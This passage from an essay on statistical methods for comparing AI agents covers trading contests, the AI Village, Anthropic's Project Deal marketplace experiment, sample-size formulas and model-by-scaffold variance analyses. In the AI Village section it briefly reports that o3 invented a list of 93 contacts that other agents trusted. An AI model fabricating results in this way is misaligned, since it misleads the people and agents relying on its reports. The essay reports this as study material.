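| DeepSeek v3.1 | +$489 | Wide limits for taking profits and losses |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −$3,081 | Almost never shorts |
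| Grok 4 | −$4,531 | Holds positions longest |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −$5,671 | Trades most often |
| GPT-5 | −$6,267 | Shorts often, lowest stated confidence |

Sources disagree about whether the season had a baseline. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), an overview of the contests, says there was no Bitcoin benchmark. But 80eight describes a dotted line on the results chart for buying Bitcoin at the start and holding it, which ended about where it started. Two of the six models beat it. Holding Bitcoin without leverage is much less risky than the models' trading, though, so a model could beat this baseline by taking bigger risks in a lucky fortnight.

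A trader who bets at random with similar leverage is a fairer comparison. Ross (2025) simulated one in *Zero alpha*. By 27 October, Qwen and DeepSeek had more than doubled their money, and the random trader did as well as the best model in about 10% of simulations. That is unremarkable with six entrants. If six random traders each had a 10% chance of doing so well, and their luck was independent, at least one would do so 47% of the time (1 − 0.9⁶). Soon afterwards the market turned and most of the profit disappeared. Ross concludes that none of the final results look better than random.

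This is good evidence against skill, but it doesn't show whether the models differ, since one bad trader can be reliably worse than another. Fees are one possible cause of such a difference. Gemini paid $1,331 in fees on 238 trades, but that was less than a quarter of its loss, and Qwen paid more, $1,654, on only 43 trades.

The identical setup may also have favoured the winner. Nof1 used the highest reasoning setting for every model except Qwen3-Max, so the season's results can't show whether Qwen won because it trades better or because long reasoning makes models trade worse. In early trials, the models had lost money by trading too often, so Nof1 rewrote the prompt to encourage fewer, larger bets and to tie their size to the model's stated confidence. Those instructions suit a model that tends to state high confidence and place large bets.

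Small details of the prompt also mattered. Nof1 at first listed prices from newest to oldest, and several models read them backwards despite explicit notes about the order. A contest run with that prompt would have given an advantage to models that noticed the order.

### When the setup changes

ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* quotes Nof1's launch announcement for Season 1.5, which listed several competitions, new data, two new models and US equities. Eight models now traded tokens that track US technology stocks. Over two weeks in November and December 2025, each played four contests in parallel, with a fresh $10,000 in each. Lu, in *Emergent Behaviors of Artificial Intelligences in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, a student paper, describes the four versions:

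- New Baseline had an updated prompt and a wider range of data, including news.
- Monk Mode stressed caution and discouraged trading.
- Situational Awareness showed each model its rank and told it to come first.
- Max Leverage forced it to make highly leveraged bets.

ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that the accounts together lost about a third of their money and only 6 of the 32 finished in profit. Over the same two weeks, the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, rose about 3%, based on the opening prices Lu lists.

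The first season's ranking did not hold in the second. The new Grok 4.20 came first with an overall gain of about 12%. Shortly after the official close, according to Aigazine, Qwen and DeepSeek, the only two models to profit in the first season, were each down about 40%, while GPT-5.1, whose predecessor had come last, was down only 11%. Qwen and DeepSeek competed under the same version names as before, so an update to either model is unlikely to explain the reversal. But the market, the data, the instructions and the models' luck had all changed. Sina concludes that no model can trade well in every market. That could be true, but the results of the two contests would look much the same if the rankings were mostly noise.

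The parallel contests give each model four results, but Grok's four may not be independent, because all its accounts traded the same few stocks in the same two weeks. If each account bought the same rising share, one good guess would have raised all four results. That possibility weakens the suggestion in Finviz's *Elon Musk's Grok 4.20 Beats OpenAI, Google Models In Live Stock Trading* that Grok's success across several configurations means it didn't depend on a single strategy.

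By Lu's figures, DeepSeek lost $5,053 in its New Baseline account and gained $730 in its Monk Mode account over the same weeks. Lu credits Monk Mode's restrictions, saying they helped partly by reducing trading costs. But DeepSeek paid more in fees in Monk Mode ($1,923) than in New Baseline ($1,305), so the restrictions can't have helped by reducing its total trading costs. They may have helped in some other way, or the difference may be due to luck.

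The blog Flat Circle compared 11 trading arenas and found that at least one model made a profit in every arena, but the median model did so in only two, according to ThinkAdvisor. Sina reports that Nof1 now plans longer contests, ablations, and baselines such as buy-and-hold. Its second full season had not begun by late November 2026.

### Agents that share a room

The traders in Alpha Arena's first season hardly affected one another, because their $10,000 accounts were too small to move the price of Bitcoin. In the AI Village, agents share a group chat, so one agent's behaviour can easily change another's results, which statisticians call interference.

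In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky compares the agents by company. Claude agents led on nearly every goal. In a contest to sell merchandise, Claude Opus 4 made $126 while its competitors made about $40. OpenAI's agents tended to abandon the goal and work on spreadsheets. Gemini agents had the strangest failures. For two weeks, Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook its own misclicks for a sign that it was trapped, and it published a plea for help.

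But the agents affected one another, so a model could look unproductive because of what other agents did. While the agents in the village were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. The other agents believed it, and each lost more than eight hours to the mistake. Gemini's complaints about broken software also made other agents doubt their own computers.

Agents running side by side can also raise each other's scores. In a contest to play the most games, agents announced in a chat which games they were beating, and others copied their choices. When the organisers repeated the contest without the chat, the agents stuck with whatever game they landed on first. This ablation of the chat shows that part of the copiers' scores came from the other agents.

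Memory also complicates comparisons between models, because the village has only one instance of each, with one memory that builds up over months. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept notes on interface errors and so came to assume that its next misclick was also a bug. Tekofsky asks whether a fresh Gemini would develop the same pattern, which can't be tested with only one instance. The scaffold contributed too, because it made the agents work by clicking on a screen, which suited Gemini badly. With a direct software connection to the shop, Gemini might have listed its products in minutes.

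The company labels are also too broad. GPT-5.2 has not shown o3's failures, and Gemini 3 Pro persists where Gemini 2.5 Pro gave up. Seven of the village's 19 models in 2025 were Claude models and only two were Geminis, so Claude had more chances to come first. Still, Claude models led on nearly all of 16 varied goals, which is better evidence than winning one contest.

Tekofsky accepts most of these limits. The organisers have given some of the village's goals to single agents, and found that one agent is typically about as effective as the whole group. Running every model alone several times, with an empty memory each time, would be a much better way to compare their characters.

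### How many runs a ranking needs

Kapoor and colleagues object to ranking agents this way because evaluators usually run an open-world evaluation only once or a few times, so the variation between runs might be larger than the difference between agents.

The conclusion is firmer than the premise, which only says that the variation *might* be larger. How many runs a comparison needs depends on the size of both quantities, and a standard rule of thumb gives the number:

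n = 16 × variance / difference²

Here n is the number of runs per model, the variance is the square of the standard deviation between runs of the same setup, and the difference is the gap between the models' true averages that the experimenter wants to detect. The 16 comes from the conventional choice of a 5% chance of a false alarm when the models are equal and an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting a true difference of the stated size. For results that follow a bell curve, these conventions give 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², which is about 16.

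Suppose the snack kiosk's monthly profit has a standard deviation of $1,000, and one model earns $500 a month more than another on average. The firm would need

16 × 1,000² / 500² = 64

runs per model, or 128 months of kiosk operation in total. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000 to get one app into the App Store, so a comparison of this size would cost them $128,000. For a project like Anthropic's $20,000 compiler it would cost more than $2.5 million.

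Because the formula squares the difference, large gaps are far cheaper to detect:

| True difference in monthly profit | Runs per model |
|---|---|
| $250 | 256 |
| $500 | 64 |
| $1,000 | 16 |
| $2,000 | 4 |

The last figure is slightly too low, because the firm would have to estimate the variance from the same few runs. Comparing more than two models also requires a stricter test, because each pair adds another chance of a false positive, and four models make six pairs.

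Andon Labs ran only one radio station per model, so it couldn't do this calculation. Estimating the variance takes at least two runs of the same setup. Alpha Arena's results allow a very rough estimate. DeepSeek's accounts in New Baseline and Monk Mode ended $5,783 apart. If chance alone caused that gap, the standard deviation would be around $4,000. It would then take 85 runs of each model to separate Qwen from DeepSeek, given their $1,743 gap in the first season, and about four of each to separate Qwen from GPT-5, given their $8,499 gap.

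The order of models next to each other in the table means very little, but the gap between top and bottom might be real and would be fairly inexpensive to test. The test would need fresh runs, because picking out the best and worst results after the fact tends to exaggerate the difference. The runs should also take place in different months, since repeated runs in one fortnight show only how the models handle that fortnight's market. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a live trading benchmark that runs continuously, partly because most earlier studies covered limited periods.

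### Learning more from each run

The objection is weaker when the difference is very large. Forecasting contests are a good example because they score many separate questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that professional forecasters beat a team of AI bots by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, a statistically significant lead. In summer 2026 the professionals led by 0.26 points. If the two sides were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time.

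It is also weaker for behaviour that keeps recurring. In Nof1's trial runs, the models' rankings changed from one run to the next, but their trading habits stayed consistent. Some of these habits continued when the models moved to the stock market. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, told Bloomberg, in an article republished by ThinkAdvisor, that in the later season Claude still mostly bet on rising prices, Gemini readily shorted and Qwen readily used high leverage. A habit that persists through a new market and a new prompt probably comes from the model. But not every habit persisted, as Qwen made 43 trades in the entire first season and 1,418 in a single contest of the next.

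Ross suspects that the distinct trading patterns come only from each model's bias towards certain words. If so, it would be a mistake to treat them as investment philosophies, but this hardly affects attribution, because the bias is still a property of the model.

A single run also contains many small outcomes, such as trades, emails or broadcasts, but these depend on one another and shouldn't be counted as separate tests. Nof1 describes a bet on Bitcoin that Claude held for almost 16 hours, through 443 consecutive evaluations. Claude mostly stuck to one judgement throughout, so the evaluations don't count as 443 independent judgements. Likewise, a single fault that triggers a weather message every three minutes for 84 days produces about 40,000 broadcasts.

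Statisticians can adjust for this. If a run contains k outcomes, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, then the run carries as much information about the model's average behaviour as

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent outcomes. With 400 outcomes and a correlation of only 0.05, this comes to about 19. With a million outcomes it is still just under 20. Beyond a certain point, a longer run says more and more about that particular run and almost nothing more about what the model would do in another.

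Andon Labs could have used the same amount of airtime to run four Claude stations for six weeks each, all starting with the same model version and an empty memory. If all four had taken up a political cause, the activism would look like a property of Claude in that scaffold, whereas if only one had, it would look more like an accident of what Claude happened to read there. The shorter runs would miss behaviour that takes months to develop, so an experimenter studying slow drift has to pay for several long ones.

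## Assigning models at random in a live market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which AI agents spent one week buying and selling the belongings of 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office. Each employee was randomly assigned one of two models, so skilled hagglers were equally likely to get either.

### Four copies of one market

Claude first interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes. It asked what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The answers became the instructions for that person's agent, which had $100 to spend. Afterwards each person received a gift card for $100, plus what their agent had earned and minus what it had spent.

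The agents traded on Slack, where a program called on them in random order to post an item, make an offer or close a deal. Nobody could step in once trading began, even to approve a sale. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time, with the same people, belongings and instructions in each:

| Market | Model | Visible to participants | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Opus 4.5 for everyone | Yes | Yes |
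| B | Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, with an even chance of each | Yes | No |
| C | Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, with an even chance of each | No | No |
| D | Opus 4.5 for everyone | No | No |

Opus 4.5 was Anthropic's most capable model at the time and Haiku 4.5 its smallest. In market A, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. People then met to hand over the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

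Participants didn't find out that A was the binding market until they had completed a survey about all four. This can hardly have affected the prices, because people had already given their instructions and couldn't intervene. It was more useful for the survey, since people might have judged the deals differently if they had known which were real.

Everyone in the binding market had Opus, so no deal made by a Haiku agent led to an exchange. *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026), an independent commentary, says that money "was being transferred from Haiku users to Opus users", but those losses were hypothetical. We also don't know how many people would have backed out of a bad deal when it was time to pay.

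### What the comparisons remove

If employees had chosen their own models, people with more valuable belongings might have picked Opus, and their better results would have looked like an effect of the model. Random assignment removes this bias, but with only 69 people, chance could still have given Opus to most of those with the more valuable belongings.

Anthropic therefore also compared results within the same person, using the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, with the same belongings and instructions in both. Suppose Ana's agent closes 9 deals with Opus and 7 with Haiku, while Ben's closes 3 with Opus and 1 with Haiku. Opus adds two deals for each of them, but comparing only Ana's Opus result with Ben's Haiku result would make it seem to add eight.

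Statisticians make this comparison for many people at once by using fixed effects. A fixed effect is a separate number for each person that absorbs everything about them that stays the same from one market to the next. The number of deals can then be written as

deals = person + market + e × (Opus) + chance

where (Opus) is 1 for someone with Opus and 0 for someone with Haiku, so e is the number of deals that Opus adds. The market term absorbs anything that affected everyone in one market, such as a few popular items selling early. Anthropic estimated e at 2.07 with only the person term and 2.11 with both, so differences between the two mixed markets hardly matter here.

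For prices, Anthropic used a fixed effect for each item in place of the one for each person:

price = item + market + s × (Opus seller) + b × (Opus buyer) + chance

The item term accounts for a snowboard costing more than a bag of ping-pong balls. The term s is the extra amount that an Opus seller gets for the same item, and b is the change in price when the buyer has Opus.

The table shows Anthropic's estimates. A p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if the choice of model made no difference. The last column gives an approximate range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, calculated from the estimates and p-values.

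| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | p-value | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 | 0.8 to 3.3 |
| Chance that an item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 | −0.2 to 13.5 |
| Sale price, 44 matched items | +$3.64 | 0.011 | $0.90 to $6.40 |
| Sale price, all deals | +$2.68 | 0.030 | $0.30 to $5.10 |
| Purchase price, all deals | −$2.45 | 0.015 | −$4.40 to −$0.50 |

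The median price across the four markets was $12 and the mean was $20.05, so a couple of dollars is a noticeable advantage. But the estimates are imprecise, and an Opus seller's true advantage could be 30 cents or a quarter of the average price. The effect on an item's chance of selling is just short of statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level, but most of its interval is above zero, so the result doesn't show that Opus was no better at finding buyers.

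The two estimates for all deals use 782 sales from the four markets, but that number overstates the sample available for comparing models. Everyone in markets A and D had Opus, so sales there can't be used to compare models and mainly help estimate each item's usual price.

### A broken bicycle

One employee, Celine, wanted to sell a folding bike that was about ten years old and needed repairs. Her Opus agent suggested $75. An agent for another employee, Rowan, offered $55, and the two agents settled on $65. When a Haiku agent sold the same bike for Celine in another market, Rowan's agent bought it for $38.

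Celine's model could explain the $27 difference, but so could chance, the other agents in the market, or a change in Rowan's model. The bike's condition, Celine's instructions and how much Rowan wanted a bike can't explain it. The $65 negotiation appears to come from one of the all-Opus markets, so the two sales may have taken place in different kinds of market. Rowan had asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck, and in that negotiation it announced that it had up to $100 to spend, which would not have helped it get a low price.

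With many items, some of these other causes average out. Anthropic found 44 items that sold in both mixed markets, through Opus in one and Haiku in the other. If B and C stand for the general price levels in those two markets, the price gap for each item is one of these:

- Opus sold it in market B: gap = s + (B − C) + chance
- Opus sold it in market C: gap = s − (B − C) + chance

If about half the items are of each type, the difference between the markets cancels out and the average gap is close to s. Differences between the buyers' models may not cancel as completely. Anthropic says this is why its estimate from all deals, which accounts for the buyer's model, is slightly lower, at $2.68.

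A few large gaps also strongly affect the average. The 44 gaps add up to about $160. Anthropic's other example is a lab-grown ruby, which sold for $65 through Opus and $35 through Haiku. If the ruby and the bike are both among the 44 items, they account for $57 of the total, and the other 42 items have an average gap of only $2.46. Opus would still have an advantage, but the gap in each published example would be more than ten times that average.

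The ruby sales also suggest that the advantage may have little to do with haggling. Opus asked for $60 and several buyers bid the price up, while Haiku asked for $40 and a buyer talked it down. The $20 difference in asking prices was two thirds of the final gap.

### Sales were not random

The experiment randomized which model each person had, but not which sales took place. Anthropic warns that its price estimates might overstate Opus's effect if Opus agents found better opportunities. Whether this is an overstatement depends on what we want to measure. The $2.68 isn't a pure measure of bargaining skill, because it may include gains from finding keener buyers. But that doesn't matter to someone selling a bike, because the model was responsible for the extra money either way.

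The price estimates could also understate Opus's advantage, because unsold items have no sale price. Suppose a Haiku agent can sell a lamp only when someone offers $20, while an Opus agent can also find a buyer at $12 when demand is weak. Haiku's average price would be higher, even though its user would more often be left with an unwanted lamp.

The number of deals and the chance of a sale don't have this problem. The first includes people whose agents closed no deals, and the second includes all 575 items in each mixed market, sold or unsold. Both measures therefore give cleaner estimates of the effect of model choice, although they don't show whether the deals were good. In one unusual case, an agent bought a participant a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

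Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. These are raw averages over whatever each pair of models happened to trade, so the gap does not by itself show that Opus agents took advantage of Haiku agents. If Haiku buyers bought more snowboards and fewer ping-pong balls, they would have paid more on average even if they bargained just as well as Opus buyers.

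The gap between the two averages is $5.55, but when Anthropic holds the item fixed, having a Haiku buyer raises the price by only $2.45. Differences between the items may account for the rest. There could also be an interaction, with Haiku buyers doing particularly badly against Opus sellers. The averages for all four pairings in the mixed markets show how hard it is to tell:

| | Opus buyer | Haiku buyer |
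|---|---|---|
| Opus seller | $18.63 (115 deals) | $24.18 (93 deals) |
| Haiku seller | $18.84 (104 deals) | $19.69 (52 deals) |

By these averages, Opus did slightly worse than Haiku at selling to Opus buyers and far better at selling to Haiku buyers. This might reflect a real difference in selling ability, or just which items they sold. Testing for an interaction would require adding a term to the price equation for deals in which both agents used Opus, and probably many more deals.

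### One agent's gain and another's loss

The agents competed for the same goods and budgets. Because of this interference, Opus's advantage in a mixed market doesn't measure the effect of giving everyone Opus.

In a simple example, two people each want to sell a desk and only one person wants to buy one. The seller with Opus always closes the deal before the seller with Haiku, so Opus seems to add one sale. If both sellers have Opus, still only one desk gets sold.

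Prices work in a similar way, because every dollar a seller gains comes from a buyer. If the effects of upgrading buyers and sellers don't interact, Anthropic's estimates imply that upgrading both from Haiku to Opus would change an item's price by only 2.68 − 2.45 = $0.23. Buyers and sellers wouldn't all get better prices, but they might still benefit if better agents found more trades that suited both sides.

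The number of deals in each market gives some idea of what a general upgrade would do. The mixed markets had 364 deals between them and the all-Opus markets had 418, or 27 more per market. If each upgrade added 2.07 deals for one person without costing anyone else a deal, then upgrading the other half of a mixed market would add about

34.5 × 2.07 / 2 = 36

deals, where 34.5 is half of the 69 participants and the division by two is needed because each deal involves two people. If Opus agents only took deals away from Haiku agents, the total wouldn't change. The observed 27 is closer to 36, but that doesn't settle the matter. The two all-Opus markets had 186 and 232 deals, a difference of 46, although they had the same agents and instructions. Two markets of each kind are too few to measure a difference of 27.

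A better experiment would randomly assign each market a share of Opus agents, from none to all, with several markets at each level. The gap between Opus and Haiku users within a market would show what a person gains from having the better model, while the change in the average result as the share rises would show the effect of a general upgrade. Project Deal had no market in which everyone used Haiku.

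Competition can also make an agent fail in ways that a one-to-one test doesn't reveal. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) ran a tournament with nine types of negotiating software. An agent that had learned by trial and error in isolated negotiations reached far fewer deals once rivals competed with it for scarce demand. A version trained against rivals avoided this problem but failed because the data it received in use didn't match its training data.

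The size of the market may matter too. *Anthropic's Three Experiments* contrasts Project Deal, where agents mostly haggled one to one, with *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market where agents shop among businesses. When the number of merchants there rose from 3 to 100, consumers' results fell by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4 but by only 4.3% with the older GPT-4o. *Anthropic's Three Experiments* takes this as evidence that stronger models don't always get better outcomes. But Sonnet 4 may have started from a higher level, so its steeper fall doesn't show that it ended up with worse results than GPT-4o. The comparison is still a good reason not to expect the same $2.68 advantage in a market with hundreds of sellers.

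### Did people notice?

The survey led to the best-known claim about the experiment, that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that these people "had no idea they were losing out".

The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. Of the 28 people who had both models, 17 preferred the overall results of their Opus market and 11 preferred those of their Haiku market. This split isn't statistically significant (p = 0.345), but with so few people, only a split of 20 to 8 or wider would have been. We might also see about 61% preferring Opus if a modest majority could tell the difference.

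People also scored individual deals for fairness from 1 to 7. A score of 1 meant that one party got a bad deal, and a 7 meant that the other party did. The averages were nearly identical, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. If the parties were the buyer and the seller, these averages could hide a real difference. A Haiku user who noticed that they had paid too much for one item and sold another for too little would give one low score and one high score, which would average about 4.

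A clearer question would have been whether each deal was unfair to the participant. Anthropic says it didn't design the experiment to study this in depth, and calls for more research.

### Instructions that people chose

Anthropic also looked at whether telling an agent to bargain hard helped. One participant wanted an agent that would "negotiate hard and lowball at first", while another wanted to seem nice to colleagues. Claude read the interviews and judged which participants had asked for aggressive bargaining. Anthropic found no statistically significant benefit from these instructions and concluded that the quality of the model "mattered much more".

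Unlike the models, the instructions were not assigned at random. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the difference shrank to $0.95 (p = 0.275). This adjustment is sensible if these sellers owned more valuable things. But asking for more money is also part of bargaining hard, so the adjustment may have removed some of the effect Anthropic wanted to measure.

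Each person's agent had the same instructions in all four markets, so Anthropic had to compare people whose agents had aggressive instructions with everyone else. This is much less precise than comparing each person with themselves. Aggressive instructions raised an item's chance of selling by an estimated 5.2 percentage points (p = 0.43), not much less than the 6.6 points for Opus. The approximate 95% interval runs from −8 to 18 points, so the true effect could be larger than that of Opus or negative.

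For buyers, aggressive instructions raised the price by an estimated $0.56 (p = 0.778), with an interval from about $3.30 less to $4.50 more. That interval includes a saving as large as the $2.45 that buyers got from Opus. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the model mattered but very little evidence about whether the instructions did. Anthropic acknowledges that its finding is in some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies affect how well their agents perform.

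Anthropic could have tested the instructions by tossing a second coin for each agent to decide whether to add a line about bargaining hard to its prompt. Together with the random choice of model, this would have made a factorial design. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) recommends agents for such experiments because researchers can set their warmth and dominance exactly and run thousands of negotiations within hours. The same experiment could take months with human negotiators.

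In Project Swap, the follow-up from September 2026, employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away, and agents traded the books for them after a short chat about their tastes. Anthropic varied the agents' instructions itself, and the model again mattered more than the instructions. This is better evidence than Project Deal's, because the participants didn't choose the instructions being compared. But which matters more still depends on the models and instructions the experimenters try. Switching between two similar models might change the results less than switching from a friendly prompt to a ruthless one.

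Project Swap also measured how well the agents knew what people wanted. Participants ranked ten books, and each agent ranked the same books after a five-minute chat with its user. The agents put 61% of pairs in the same order as their users did, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic found that the market fell short mainly because agents lacked information about their users, rather than because they traded badly. A longer interview, which is a change to the scaffold, might therefore help people more than a better negotiator would.

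### Using the design elsewhere

Project Deal worked as an experiment partly because agents represented both buyers and sellers. Anthropic could start four markets from the same interviews, and no agent needed any memory of the other markets. If employees had haggled for themselves, someone who had sold a bike for $65 in one market would have been unlikely to accept $38 in the next. The hundreds of small deals also helped because they gave several results to compare for each person and for many of the items.

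Anthropic's office shop had real customers, so the company couldn't run a second copy of the same month. It could have randomly assigned each customer to either the old model or the new one. But both models would have sold from the same stock, and employees could have told each other which one gave better discounts.

Fundraising is a more promising case. An experimenter could choose at random which model writes to each potential donor, then compare the models' average donations, counting people who give nothing as zero. This would work best if the donors didn't know one another. A compiler project would be harder to test this way, because it produces only one large result.

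Even with many agents, it can be hard to tell exactly what an experiment compares. *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (2026) studied 200 trading agents from four families of models. Each agent was a manager that gave research tasks to helper agents, and all four families used the same helper models. A difference between families would therefore show the effect of changing only the manager. The managers could also read one another's posts on shared boards, so 50 managers on one board wouldn't provide 50 independent results. The platform records which posts and scores each manager will see, so researchers can check whether a trading idea could have come from another agent.

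Random assignment also doesn't make the participants typical. Those in Project Deal were volunteers from an AI company trading with colleagues, and some cared more about being nice than about the price. Strangers with more money at stake might give their agents very different instructions, and a better model's advantage could be larger or smaller among them.

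## Crossing models with scaffolds

Project Deal varied the model behind each agent but ran every agent in the same trading software, so it couldn't show whether Opus would have had the same advantage in a different scaffold. Experimenters can test this with a factorial design, which runs every model in every scaffold. The results form a grid with a column for each model and a row for each scaffold. Filling the grid takes many runs, so researchers have mostly used benchmark tasks that last minutes or hours.

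### Dividing up a grid of scores

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran five models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, such as calculating risk scores and resolving insurance denials. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 8,025 attempts. They write the average score from one run of a model in a scaffold as

score = overall mean + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction + run-to-run noise

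The model effect is the model's average score over all scaffolds and runs, minus the overall mean. The scaffold effect is the same calculation for a scaffold, averaged over all models and runs. The interaction is what remains of a model-scaffold pair's average score after subtracting the overall mean and both effects. Noise is the difference between a single run's score and its pair's average. Squaring each term and summing the squares over the whole grid gives that term's contribution to the variance.

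In the invented snack kiosk example, the old model and scaffold made $100 and the new ones made $500, and four different stories could explain the gain. Without noise, the shares for those stories would be:

| What might be true | Model | Scaffold | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model does most of the work | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| The scaffold does most of the work | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| Neither helps without the other | 33% | 33% | 33% |
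| Either one is enough | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The last two rows are identical, although the firm needs both upgrades in one case and only one in the other. The two cases differ in the sign of the interaction, which squaring removes. Anyone deciding what to buy should therefore look at the grid as well as the shares.

In the medical study, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the scaffold for 12%, their interaction for 12% and noise for 18%, averaged over four kinds of task. The interaction share is probably too high. Each model-scaffold pair's average comes from only three runs, so some pairs would look unusually well matched by luck. A 5 × 5 grid has 4 × 4 = 16 independent interaction terms, while the repeat runs provide 25 × 2 = 50 independent measurements of noise. Noise should therefore add about 16/50 of 18%, or 6 percentage points, to the interaction share, half of what Wang and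 colleagues found.

The shares of variance also differed by task. When agents had to find facts in long patient histories, the scaffold and its interaction with the model accounted for 40% of the variance. On clinical data workflows, where agents rarely succeeded, noise accounted for 40%.

On the two kinds of task that required a written answer, the logs show that a bad scaffold mostly stopped the agent from finishing and had much less effect on the quality of the answers it did give. Scaffolds differed by up to 54 percentage points in how often the agent delivered an answer, but on questions that agents answered in every scaffold, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points.

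### A grid of twelve scores

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, built a much smaller grid with τ-bench, which tests agents on customer-service requests from a simulated customer. They ran three models in the four scaffolds that come with the benchmark. Each pair attempted the same 15 retail tasks once. The table shows the fraction of tasks solved, with row and column means added:

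| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.689 |
| Few-shot | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 | 0.622 |
| Act | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 | 0.644 |
| ReAct | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 | 0.467 |
| Mean | 0.667 | 0.567 | 0.583 | 0.606 |

The largest change within one model is GPT-4o's drop from 0.667 with tool-calling to 0.400 with ReAct, a swing of 0.267. That is the difference between solving ten tasks and solving six. If the two scores came from separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the swing would be

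√(0.667 × 0.333 / 15 + 0.400 × 0.600 / 15) ≈ 0.18

which gives an approximate 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.61. The swing is also the largest of 18 possible comparisons (three models with six pairs of scaffolds each), so it probably exaggerates the true difference.

Both scaffolds ran on the same tasks, however, so we can compare them task by task. GPT-4o solved six tasks only with tool-calling and two only with ReAct, and got the same result with both on the other seven. If the scaffolds were equally good, the eight tasks with different results would split at least as unevenly as 6 to 2 about 29% of the time.

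Pairing usually makes a comparison more precise, because a task that is hard in both scaffolds no longer adds noise to the difference. The standard error of a paired difference is

√((share of tasks that differ − difference²) / number of tasks)

For GPT-4o, the paired standard error is √((8/15 − 0.267²) / 15), or about 0.18, the same as without pairing. Pairing didn't reduce it because success on a task with one scaffold didn't predict success with the other. With ReAct, GPT-4o solved 40% of the tasks it had solved with tool-calling and 40% of those it had failed. For Sonnet, pairing reduces the standard error of the gap between its best and worst scaffolds from 0.17 to 0.14. Even with pairing, an experimenter would need about 50 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a true swing of 0.267.

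There is better evidence that ReAct is a poor scaffold for this benchmark, because all three models did worst with it. If the four scaffolds were equally good, the same scaffold would come last for all three models about one time in sixteen, ignoring ties. This is suggestive, but the scores are noisy. When Zhang and colleagues reran Sonnet once with tool-calling under the same configuration, its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867.

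The ranking of the models also changes from row to row. GPT-4o ties with Sonnet under Act and comes last under ReAct. This may reflect an interaction between model and scaffold, but the effect is too small to separate from noise with one trial per cell. Without any interaction, we would expect GPT-4o to score 0.606 − 0.022 − 0.139 = 0.444 with ReAct, and it scored 0.400. That gap is two thirds of one task, and no cell in the table is more than three quarters of a task from the score predicted this way.

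Scaffolds account for 70% of the variance among these twelve scores and models for 19%, almost the reverse of the medical study. Much of the scaffold share is due to the ReAct row. Without it, scaffolds account for 21% of the variance and models for 56%.

### Why the shares change with the sample

*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) found the same sensitivity in a much larger set of results: 166 public runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Across these runs, the model accounted for 53% of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 38%, and the particular pairing of model and scaffold for 9%.

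But teams had submitted whichever combinations they liked, and 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold. If a model and a scaffold appear only together, the data show only their joint performance, and any division of credit between them depends on the statistical model's assumptions. Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on a connected core of 35 runs, in which every model appeared in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold had at least two models. In that core, the model accounted for 81%, the scaffold for 14% and the pair for 5%.

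The core provides better evidence on how to divide the credit, but its estimates are imprecise. The scaffold's 14% has a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The core also contains a more varied set of models. On Bulut's scale, the variance between scaffolds fell only from 1.19 to 0.85, while the variance between models tripled from 1.66 to 5.11. If it had stayed at 1.66, the scaffold's share in the core would have been

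0.85 / (1.66 + 0.85 + 0.31) = 30%

where 0.31 is the variance between pairs. So the scaffold share fell mostly because the models differed more from one another. It would rise again in a comparison between this year's leading models, if those are close in ability. This is what Lewontin warned about with genes and environments.

A small share of the variance can still mean a large effect. Bulut measures ability in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of success. A variance of 0.85 means that scaffolds typically differ from their average by about 0.92 on this scale. Moving an agent from an average scaffold to one 0.92 better would raise its success rate from 50% to 72% on tasks of medium difficulty.

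The shares were similar, at 88%, 8% and 4%, on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 terminal tasks that more models had attempted in several scaffolds. Bulut cautions that none of these effects are causal, because the teams chose their models and scaffolds together. A team with a better scaffold might also have had access to a better model.

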